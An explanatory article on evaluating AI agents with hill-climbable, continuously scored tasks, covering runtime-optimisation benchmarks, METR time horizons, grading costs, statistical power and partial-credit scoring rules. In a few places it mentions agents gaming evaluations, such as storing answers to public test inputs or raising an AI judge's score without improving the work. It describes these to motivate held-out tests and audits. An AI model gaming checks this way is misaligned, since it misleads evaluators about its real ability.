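# Hill-climbable tasks with continuous scores as a measure of AI capability

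## What makes a task hill-climbable and its score continuous

A task is hill-climbable if an AI agent can check its progress easily and often, and can improve its result in small steps. An agent here means an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to write and run code. Researchers like to compare agents on such tasks because a program can score the results, and because the score usually has many possible values, so small differences between agents show up. It is much less clear what a high score implies about work that no program can judge.

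### Speeding up a slow program

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks in which an agent tries to speed up scientific software, such as a program that simulates air flowing around a wing. The agent gets a working program, eight hours, and a public test that it can call repeatedly. Each call rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs (typically two), and reports whether the outputs are correct and how long the run took. If something breaks, the test reports which step failed.

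The agent then works in a loop. It proposes a change, such as a different compiler setting or a faster way to solve the same equations, and runs the test. If the outputs are still correct and the runtime has dropped, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. Computer scientists call this procedure hill climbing because, if each possible version of the program is a point in a landscape whose height is the score, the loop only moves upward. The test is a checker, a program that scores a result without human judgment.

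The loop can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no single small change improves, although a better one exists further away. Liu and colleagues found a near example in a program called QiboTN, where one code change gave a speedup of 1.01× by itself and 6.4× once another change was in place. A 1% gain is hard to detect, because when they timed the unmodified programs of all 32 tasks against their own baselines, the readings ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×. An agent that tried the change alone would have had good reason to drop it. If the other change had also gained nothing by itself, a strict hill climber would have stopped there permanently. AI agents can read the code, guess that two changes belong together and try both at once, but they can still get stuck in the same way.

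The final score comes from a held-out test, which uses data or test cases that the agent cannot see while it works, rather than from the public test. After the agent finishes, a second checker rebuilds the program and runs it on private inputs, typically four, which are often larger than the public ones or freshly randomised. For the wing, these are different air speeds and angles. The score is the fraction of the original runtime saved, or zero if the program fails the correctness checks.

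The second checker is needed because an agent could store the answers to the two public inputs in a file and read them back, which would produce an excellent result on the public test. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for speeding up software, warns that large raw speedups may come from measurement artefacts, shortcuts in the workload or overfitting to the visible tests. Its developers add hidden tests and audit what the agent did, but they do not think these measures catch everything.

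### Three conditions

A task counts as hill-climbable when it meets three conditions:

1. The agent can cheaply check a good proxy of its score, with no limit on the number of checks.
2. The agent will rarely have to discard a partly working solution because the problem needs a fundamentally different approach.
3. The scoring is fine-grained enough for the agent to raise its score in small increments.

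A proxy for the real score can satisfy the first condition. In the wing task, the agent never sees its real score, because the private inputs set it, but the public test is a good proxy. Sometimes the agent has to build the proxy itself, for instance by holding out part of its data and testing on that. If the evaluator allows only five checks, the condition fails however accurate the checks are, because the agent must ration them.

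Runtime tasks meet the first and third conditions well, but the QiboTN case suggests that they meet the second less reliably. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark built on real software repositories, has a similar structure. It gives the agent a codebase and a slow workload, and the agent must speed up the workload while the relevant unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) still pass. Runtime provides a continuous score for the solutions that pass.

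All three conditions are matters of degree, so a yes or no answer for each is a simplification. The definition also does not imply that agents do better on tasks that meet them. That has to be tested empirically, and one statistical analysis of tasks from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR showed little evidence of such an effect.

### A continuous score is a separate property

Whether a task is hill-climbable is separate from whether its score is continuous. A continuous score can take many values, so it separates slightly better results from slightly worse ones, while a pass/fail score has only two values. The type of score describes how the evaluator grades the finished result, whereas hill-climbability depends on what the agent can see and do before it submits. There are tasks with both properties, with only one of them, and with neither.

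Saving runtime is both hill-climbable and continuously scored. The continuous score affects how agents rank. In the results of Liu and colleagues, Kimi K3 has a higher average score than GPT-6.1 Terra, 42.5% against 37.9%, because its speedups were larger. Grading correctness alone would have reversed their order, since GPT-6.1 Terra produced a correct program on all 32 tasks and Kimi K3 on only 28.

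A forecasting task has a continuous score but is not hill-climbable. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent for the probability that a certain bill becomes law by June, and grades the answer by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the bill becomes law, 0 if it does not). The score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the agent can't use it to improve its answer because it must submit before the outcome is known. The same is true of any task where the evaluator hides a fine-grained score and the agent has no way to build a substitute.

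Hiding the score does not always have this effect. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes optimisation tasks where the grade depends on the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's, and hidden tests check both correctness and speed. An agent that knows neither the tests nor the expert's speedup can still time its own code, and making the program faster will usually improve the ratio.

An agent can also climb some pass/fail tasks. If a task counts as solved only when all 200 visible tests pass, the grade has two values, but the agent can see the number of passing tests rise from 120 to 150 to 190. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a less obvious case among METR's tasks, in which the agent must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a 30× improvement. This takes a human expert about eight hours. The agent can watch a 4× improvement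 become 12× even if the final record only shows whether it reached the target. It seems more useful to apply the third condition to the score the agent sees while working, because the agent uses that score to decide what to try next. A stricter reading, which applies the condition to the final grade, would exclude both tasks.

The fourth combination is the plain exam question. In the shortest task that Kwa and colleagues describe, which takes a person three seconds, the agent has to pick out the shell script from the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. It gives one answer, which is either right or wrong, so it has no partial score to improve on.

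### Sorting kinds of work

Work that comes with a test suite is close to the ideal case. In one task from Kwa and colleagues, the agent must write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. A checker can count how many converted files match the expected ones, but that count doesn't measure whether another programmer could maintain the script or how it would handle a file unlike any in the tests.

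When the task is to reduce a program's runtime, a checker can time the program and compare outputs on the inputs it runs. The speedup may not carry over to another machine, and *PERFOPT-Bench* notes that its speedups depend on the hardware, the compiler version and the inputs. A checker that only times the program also won't detect whether the faster code has become unreadable.

Prediction error is similar. An agent training a model to predict house prices can set aside some of its data and measure the average error on it after every change. The evaluator then measures the error on a held-out test. Neither measurement shows whether next year's houses will resemble this year's, or whether average error is the right metric. A bank, for example, might care far more about a few huge mistakes than about many small ones.

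Packing problems, such as fitting as many equal circles as possible into a square, have the cleanest checker, which can confirm that no circles overlap and count them exactly. The score has no timing noise, and a task that uses one particular square needs no held-out test because the packing is itself the answer. Packing problems have trouble with the second condition because the best arrangement may look nothing like the second best, so an agent that has packed the square fairly well may have to empty it and start again. The checker also usually can't measure how far a packing is from the best possible one.

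A one-line bug fix is easy to verify but not hill-climbable, because the check only shows whether the bug is still present and a partial fix earns no credit. The check also can't easily distinguish a repair of the cause from a patch that hides the symptom. Agents may still do very well on such fixes, because a short, familiar task doesn't require gradual improvement. Easy-to-verify tasks are therefore a broader category than hill-climbable ones, and an argument about one category does not automatically apply to the other.

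Experiment design is harder to classify as hill-climbable or not. A checker can compute what a design costs and test whether the analysis code runs. With a simulator, it can also estimate how often the experiment would detect an effect of a given size, and an agent could climb that number. But it cannot determine whether the effect is worth looking for, or whether a rival explanation missing from the simulator would produce the same data. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI in 2026, its researchers had to score the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

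A checker can usefully confirm that the cases cited in a legal memo exist, that the quotations match and that the memo covers every issue on a list. But a memo can pass all these checks and still leave out the precedent that decides the case. The best evidence on whether the advice was sound may be a judgment a year later, if the dispute reaches court at all.

Choosing a research direction falls furthest short of the conditions. Newsroom America gives it as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Years later, a checker could count the papers and citations a direction produced, but it could not measure what the same people would have found had they worked on something else. There is also no easy way to go back and try again.

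Open-ended work, such as experiment design, legal memos and research directions, has no agreed automatic score, so people must judge its quality themselves or wait for real outcomes. Attaching a number to such work makes it hill-climbable only if the number is a good proxy for quality, as the first condition requires. An evaluator could have a second language model grade a memo from 0 to 100, giving the agent a cheap, fine-grained score to raise edit by edit, but it would be unclear whether that score was a good proxy. If the agent learns to raise the score without improving the memo, that is evaluation gaming, the same fault as storing the answers to the public inputs.

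### The time horizon

Much of the evidence about agents is reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate if it has no such times. The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues convert continuous scores to this form with a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, the threshold is the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. A technical note by METR (2026) gives an equivalent formula, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where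 p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the human times fit a newcomer to the project better than someone who knows it well. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI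 hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

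According to the METR note, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and hill-climbable tasks are part of the reason. The note puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but this drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Almost all of the drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks, which are optimisation problems on which the model did unusually well. Every task in the suite was scored automatically. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Horizons from before and after the update may therefore reflect rather different mixtures of work.

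## Why an automatic graded score costs less than judging open-ended work

An evaluation of AI agents has five main costs: building the tasks, paying people to do them for comparison, grading each run, settling disagreements between graders, and repeating runs to average out luck. Automatic scoring removes almost all the cost of grading and settling disagreements. It does little to reduce the cost of paying people to do the tasks or of running the agent, and it often makes the tasks harder to build.

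### Grading and disagreement

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on professional work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For each task, experts in the occupation compared unlabeled results from the model and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team ran each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade every result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of work if the experts made each comparison separately. Professionals would take about 1,540 hours to do all 220 tasks once, at the benchmark's average of seven hours per task, so grading one model would take longer than doing the work. The team can reuse the human results for the next model but has to pay for the grading again.

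*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by an agent to reproduce a machine learning paper's results from scratch. The paper instead used a language model as the judge, which checked each attempt against a long list of requirements for about $66. This was much cheaper than an expert, but the judge made errors. Measured against human grades, its F1 score was 0.83, where random guessing got 0.49 and perfect agreement would be 1. A stronger judge model cost $830, about twelve times as much, and scored only 0.84.

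A checker for a runtime task needs neither an expert nor a judge model, so grading costs only machine time.

Experts also disagree. In GDPval, two experts who graded the same result agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other chose a win or a loss. Graders who picked at random among win, tie and loss would reach about 56% on this measure, so a single expert's verdict is weak evidence.

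Much of the disagreement seems to come from the question rather than from careless graders. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters agreed 99.8% of the time because they checked single factual requirements, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance. That figure isn't strictly comparable with GDPval's, since GDPval's experts ranked whole pieces of work. But when graders have to decide for themselves what counts, they can differ before they grade anything. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people working independently wrote an average of 10.7 grading criteria per task, and their lists differed by 3.6 criteria.

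AI judges have the same problem. GDPval's AI grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a compromise for companies that want to test AI on their own work. An AI judge grades everything, at least two experts grade a random sample, and a third expert settles their disputes. The company then uses the experts' scores to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge averages 70 points over 500 results, but scores 6 points higher than the experts on the 40 results that both have graded. The corrected average is 64. This method reduces expert hours but doesn't eliminate them. An automatic checker gives the same result the same score every time, apart from timing noise, so nobody has to pay for a second grader.

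### Human comparison and repeated runs

To estimate the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded and so gave a usable time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein estimated from memory that the main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

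Longer tasks make this worse. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would take the job. METR already relies mostly on estimates of human time for long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of its task suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Automatically checking whether a person has finished a task doesn't reduce the time they need to do it.

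Evaluators can avoid the cost of human attempts if they only want to rank agents, since they can compare the runtimes of the agents' code directly. They need human attempts to express a score in human terms, as a time horizon does, or to set a target such as the expert speedup in *PerfAgent*.

An automatic checker makes repeated runs cheaper to grade, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the runs themselves. Results vary from run to run, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. In PaperBench, one 12-hour run cost about $400 in 2025, so three runs on each of the 20 papers would cost $24,000 for one model. Expert grading would add $60,000 if each attempt took 20 hours to grade at $50 an hour. The AI judge would add about $4,000, and a checker would add close to nothing.

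### The judgment moves into the checker

Rein told Filan that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people about the tasks that AI companies buy, mainly for training. A task and its grader usually cost $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000. One founder told them that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it is hard to game. Judged tasks also take a lot of work to build. Each GDPval task went through five human reviews on average, and each PaperBench list of requirements took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the original paper.

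A checker saves money because evaluators pay for it only once. If human graders are paid $50 an hour, $2,000 buys about 40 GDPval comparisons. GDPval uses nine comparisons per task for each model, so testing five models takes 45. By then, a task that cost $2,000 to build with a checker is cheaper than a judged task that cost nothing to build.

People still have to use judgment, but they do it in advance, when they decide what the scoring program should measure, which outputs count as correct and how much tolerance to allow. A mistake in the scoring program affects every run, and repeating the runs won't reveal it, whereas a careless expert spoils only one comparison and other experts may outvote them.

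Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research using the original code. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and put the model in less restrictive agent software, the score rose to 95%. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from each change. Repeating the original test many times would have made the 42% more precise but would not have corrected the faults.

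These mistakes can also favour one agent over another. Anthropic reports that in several METR tasks, agents were told to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to game or the scoring had errors.

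### Wei's five properties

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out in 2025 what makes a task cheap to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku may take many attempts to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid. Other tasks work the opposite way. It takes a moment to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei lists five properties of easily verified tasks:

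1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei wanted to explain which tasks are easy to train AI on, since training requires scoring a very large number of attempts. The same properties reduce the cost of evaluation. If everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a third person isn't needed to settle disagreements between graders, and fast parallel checks make it affordable to grade repeated runs. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or thorough test cases, which is the work that makes a checker costly to build.

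The list doesn't cover whether an agent can reach a good solution in small steps, so a task can have all five properties and still be hard to climb. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can check and rank the answers immediately, but an agent can easily get stuck, as in other packing problems.

According to Wei, virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and it would be hard for a benchmark without them to become popular. If that is right, the published record of AI progress comes mostly from tasks that are cheap to check, and it would do so even if AI were improving just as fast at other tasks. Starace and colleagues accepted a higher grading cost for PaperBench because they thought that scoring functions like those in METR's RE-Bench could not capture the full range of research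 work.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth property because they mark each solution as simply right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging the marks over many examples, which gives the model a continuous score but still doesn't rank two wrong solutions to the same problem. Evaluators can also average repeated attempts at one question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) mentions a mathematics test with only 30 questions that one group of evaluators ran ten times, and it uses each question's average over the repeats as a continuous score. Both methods need many attempts to produce a graded score, while a runtime task produces one after a single attempt.

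### More information from each run

Suppose two agents attempt a task with scores from 0 to 1. The weaker agent averages 0.50 and the stronger one 0.60, and the scores of each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. An evaluator wants enough runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equal agents (5% significance). The standard formula for the number of runs per agent is

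n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation, d is the difference between the averages, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance and power. With s = 0.15 and d = 0.10, n is about 36.

Now suppose that the evaluator only records whether each run passed. The formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two agents' pass rates. The result depends heavily on the pass mark:

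| What the evaluator records | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | averages 0.50 | averages 0.60 | about 36 |
| Pass above 0.55 | passes 37% | passes 63% | about 54 |
| Pass above 0.90 | passes 0.4% | passes 2.3% | about 570 |
| Pass above 0.20 | passes 97.7% | passes 99.6% | about 570 |

At PaperBench's $400 per run, the comparison would cost about $29,000 with the continuous score, $43,000 with a pass mark of 0.55 and $456,000 with a pass mark of 0.90. The last estimate is rough because the weaker agent would pass only about twice in 570 runs, and the stronger one about 13 times.

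A continuous score therefore has a modest advantage when the pass mark lies between the two agents and a very large one when it lies far from their present ability. *Checking assumptions*, an article on health research, describes a case of the same effect, in which splitting a continuous variable at its median loses as much power as throwing away 36% of the data. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. In the example, the number of runs falls by a third, from 54 to 36.

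Pass/fail grades can also hide changes. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats a verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If all the scores move proportionally closer to the cutoff or further from it, none crosses it, so every verdict stays the same. Cole constructed 14 such changes from an AI judge's grades. All of them showed up when the judge used three grades, but none did with pass/fail.

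Needing fewer runs can tempt evaluators to test too narrowly. Thirty-six runs on one task can show that an agent is better at that task, but they provide little evidence about other tasks. *The small trial problem* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a back surgery trial planned for only 15 patients per group because it measured pain on a continuous scale. It argues that a trial's size should reflect how much patients differ in practice, and it favours a threshold for each patient despite the usual statistical advice. There is a case for thresholds in AI evaluation too. If a company can only use results above 0.90, it needs to know the pass rates of 0.4% and 2.3%, and it can't safely work them out from the averages unless the scores follow a bell curve.

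### Headroom

In the row for a pass mark of 0.20, the test is too easy. Both agents pass almost every time, and the evaluator needs as many runs to separate them as when both almost always fail. A test is saturated when agents pass nearly everything they can pass, so it no longer separates good agents from better ones. Headroom is how much a score can still rise.

A runtime score can usually measure further improvement after a pass/fail score has reached its maximum. In the trading-tool task from Kwa and colleagues, two agents that always reach the 30× speedup target would get the same pass/fail score, even if their runtimes showed that one reached 35× and the other 60×. METR loses this information when it converts such scores to passes and failures.

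The headroom eventually runs out. A program that must read 100 gigabytes from a disk that delivers 10 gigabytes per second needs at least ten seconds, unless the agent finds a way to read less. Wei's hexagon problem has a mathematical limit, since some outer hexagon is the smallest possible. As agents approach a limit, the differences between them shrink. If the gap in the worked example fell from 0.10 to 0.02 and the spread stayed the same, the evaluator would need 25 times as many runs, or about 880 per agent. The choice of scale can also hide headroom. On a scale of runtime saved, a 10× speedup scores 90% and a 100× speedup scores 99%.

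Scores on tests with right and wrong answers often stop rising before they reach 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, has a practical maximum score of about 93% because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to Lee. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise.

As METR's suite saturates, its estimates become less certain rather than levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper bound on its time horizon, and Lee gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR went from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3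 times the central estimate. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated. Each time METR replaces tasks, it must pay for new ones and for timing people on them. A task whose score still had room to rise would postpone that expense.

Human judging can also leave room for scores to rise. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their win rate has no fixed upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human results with those of a stronger model once models win most comparisons. But each replacement requires more hours of grading. The experts also agreed with each other most often about the weaker models, whose results were easier to tell apart from a professional's. Judging therefore seems to get harder as models improve, whereas comparing the runtimes of two excellent programs is as easy as comparing those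 of two poor ones, at least until the runtimes become too short to measure reliably.

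## How partial credit is calculated

A checker returns a raw result, such as 50 seconds or 38 tests passed. The evaluator needs a rule for converting raw results into scores, including partial credit, and usually another for combining scores from different tasks. Several rules are reasonable, and the choice between them can change which agent ranks first.

### Valid results only

The fastest program is one that does nothing, and the lightest bridge is one with no steel in it. An evaluator therefore has to check that a result is valid before giving it any credit. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks such as designing trusses and scheduling factory jobs, makes this check part of the definition of a task. For each candidate solution x, the evaluator returns two values:

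- v(x), which is 1 if x meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise
- s(x), a score where higher is better, which has a meaning only when v(x) = 1

The agent gets a fixed number of attempts, B, and its final score is

s* = the highest s(x) among attempts 0 to B for which v(x) = 1

Attempt 0 is the starting solution, which is always valid, so an agent whose later attempts are all invalid keeps the starting score. Invalid attempts still count against the budget.

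One of the tasks is to design a charging schedule for a lithium-ion battery. A higher current charges the battery faster but also heats and damages it, so the simulator enforces limits on voltage, temperature and wear. Without these limits, an agent could keep improving its score by raising the current until it ruined the battery.

Evaluators can also put a price on a fault instead of forbidding it. In another *Frontier-Eng* task, the agent writes a policy that controls a data centre's cooling, its battery and the timing of its computing jobs. The score for each test scenario, which cannot go below zero, is

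100 × √(0.85 × carbon saved + 0.15 × water saved) − 5 × dropped jobs − 0.5 × overdue jobs

where the savings are fractions of what a do-nothing policy uses. A policy that saves 16% of both carbon and water but drops four jobs scores 40 − 20 = 20. A policy that saves 4% of both and drops no jobs also scores 20. Some operators would strongly prefer one of these to the other, so the score depends on a judgment about how bad a dropped job is.

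### Fraction of tests passed

For software, the simplest form of partial credit is the fraction of tests passed. If some tests matter more than others, the evaluator can give each one a weight and divide the total weight of the passed tests by the total weight of all tests. Either way, the score is misleading when the tests don't correspond to separate pieces of useful work.

Tests often overlap, so one bug can affect the score several times. Suppose a program that reads invoices has ten tests, and six fail because it misreads dates. An agent that fixes the dates gains 60 percentage points, while an agent that fixes a currency error covered by one test gains 10, even if both bugs cost the user the same amount. Tasks can overlap in the same way. METR groups similar tasks into families of 1 to 20 and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts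 as much as four unrelated tasks, which is a compromise between counting it as 16 and counting it as one.

Easy tests can also outnumber the essential one. If 19 tests check an online shop's page layout and one checks whether the shop charges customers the right amount, a shop that always charges the wrong amount can score 95%. Giving the payment test half of the weight reduces that score to 50%, which still seems too high.

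Some results are useless until they are complete. SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which people use to check whether the file has changed. If programs were scored by the fraction of fingerprints they got right, one that got 99 out of 100 right would score 99%, but nobody could rely on it because they wouldn't know which fingerprint was wrong. *Frontier-Eng* gives no credit for speed on this task unless the fingerprints match those of a trusted program. The fraction of correct fingerprints may still be a decent measure of the agent's progress, but it doesn't measure how useful the program is.

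Multiplying scores instead of adding them is another way to stop good results from making up for a failed one. In a task where the agent tunes the controls of a small drone, *Frontier-Eng* takes the geometric mean of the scores from several flights, multiplying the n scores and taking the nth root. If the drone breaks a constraint in any flight, the overall score is zero.

### Improvement over the starting score

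When an agent has to improve an existing solution, the evaluator can divide the improvement by the starting score. For a runtime, this gives (start − s) / start, the fraction of runtime saved. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu et al.) uses this formula. It doesn't require an estimate of the best possible result, but it doesn't account for how much room there was to improve either, so saving 5% on a carefully tuned program counts for much less than saving 80% on a poorly optimized one.

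Relative improvement also depends on whether the evaluator reports accuracy or error rate. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a relative improvement of 5.6%. The same change cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, a relative improvement of 50%.

Normalisation between a starting score and a reference score fixes this particular problem:

normalised score = (s − start) / (reference − start)

The starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1. If the starting accuracy is 90% and the reference accuracy is 98%, an accuracy of 95% scores (95 − 90) / (98 − 90) = 0.625. Using error rates instead gives the same score, (5 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.625.

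Leaving out the starting score can make a weak result look strong. In *Frontier-Eng*'s factory scheduling tasks, the score is 100 × (best known completion time / achieved completion time), capped at 100. A schedule 25% longer than the best known one scores 80. If the agent started with a schedule that would score 75, it has gained only 5 of the 25 points available.

A normalised score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and many evaluators clip it to that range. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for its engineering tasks, and names RE-Bench as an earlier benchmark with a normalised score of this kind. Without clipping, one very bad result can outweigh many good ones. If a program starts at 100 seconds, the reference is 10 seconds and the agent slows it to 1,000 seconds, the score is −10, which cancels ten perfect results. With clipping, the agent scores 0, the same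 as if it had changed nothing. That is reasonable if the user can keep the old program, but not if the slower version is already in use. Clipping at 1 removes any credit for beating the reference, so it also removes the headroom that makes continuous scores attractive.

### The same results on different scales

Suppose two programs each take 100 seconds at the start, and the reference time for both is 10 seconds. Agent A gets both down to 50 seconds. Agent B gets one down to 10 seconds and leaves the other at 100.

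With linear normalisation, A scores (100 − 50) / (100 − 10) = 0.56 on each program. B scores 1 on one program and 0 on the other, an average of 0.50, so A is ahead. Logarithmic normalisation replaces every runtime by its logarithm, which gives

log(100/s) / log(100/10)

A now scores log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 on each program. B still averages 0.50, so B is ahead. Other common rules also disagree:

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
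|---|---|---|---|
| Average fraction of runtime saved | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Linear normalisation | 0.56 | 0.50 | A |
| Logarithmic normalisation | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| Average speedup | 2× | 5.5× | B |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| Tasks with at least a 2× speedup | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | A |
| Tasks that reach the reference | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | B |

Linear normalisation gives equal credit for each second saved. This suits someone who runs each program once a day, because they wait 100 seconds in total for A's programs and 110 for B's. Logarithmic normalisation gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 100 seconds to 50 counts as much as going from 20 to 10. It may be the better measure of skill if each halving is about as hard as the one before. An agent's lead on both scales is much stronger evidence than a lead on one.

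### Ranking the agents

*Frontier-Eng* avoids choosing a scale by ranking the agents on each task and averaging the ranks. Its tasks have raw scores in units as different as kilograms and megabits per second, and many have no known best result to use as a reference. If there are N tasks, the average rank of agent m is

R(m) = (1/N) × (sum of m's ranks on the N tasks)

where rank 1 is the best and tied agents share the average of their places.

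Nine models attempted all 47 tasks, with 100 attempts per task. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. Its rank varied widely between tasks, with 24 first places and eight last places. Its average also varied between runs. An earlier run under the same protocol had an average rank of 5.68, so a lead of 0.09 is very weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is the better model.

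Ranks don't reflect the size of a win, as *Frontier-Eng* acknowledges. They also depend on which other agents take part. If A beats B on one task and B beats A on another, they tie with an average rank of 1.5. If agent C then joins and finishes between them on the first task and behind both on the second, A's ranks stay at 1 and 2 but B's become 3 and 1. A moves ahead although neither agent's results have changed.

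To restore some information about how far apart the scores are, *Frontier-Eng* also reports the share of tasks on which each model comes within a given ratio of the best score. Some scores are negative, so it first shifts the scores on each task to make the worst one equal to 1. This makes the ratios depend on the units. Scores of 0.99 and 0.50 become 1.49 and 1, a ratio of about 1.5. Written as percentages, the same scores are 99 and 50, which become 50 and 1, a ratio of 50. The share of tasks on which a model is the outright best doesn't depend on the units.

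### Three anchors in AI4AI-Bench

A few months later, some of the same researchers took a different approach in *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can improve the algorithms that train AI models. Each of the ten tasks is a working research codebase. The agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training method, and can measure its progress without limit using a proxy that takes little compute. The evaluators then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a test that the agent could not run. The baseline is the score of the original code, run and tested in the same way.

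Chi and colleagues wanted what they call a dense score, one that separates results along the whole range. They argue that recording only whether each agent beat the baseline would treat a narrow failure like a complete one and a marginal success like a large one. It would also make the tasks less useful for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the scores of its attempts. On most of the tasks, most attempts don't beat the baseline, so they would all get the same score and the agent couldn't learn which of them were better.

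Their scale has three fixed points. The uninformative point is the result of a model that knows nothing about the task, such as 50% when it has to pick the better of two answers. It scores 0. The baseline scores 0.1, and the optimum, the best value the metric can take, scores 1. For a result x, the formula is

- at or below the baseline: 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ(uninformative)) / (φ(baseline) − φ(uninformative))
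- above the baseline: 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(baseline)) / (φ(optimum) − φ(baseline))

The function φ leaves most metrics unchanged. Where necessary, it reverses a metric so that higher values are better, changes its spacing, or both. Scores stay between 0 and 1, and an agent that returns no model gets 0.

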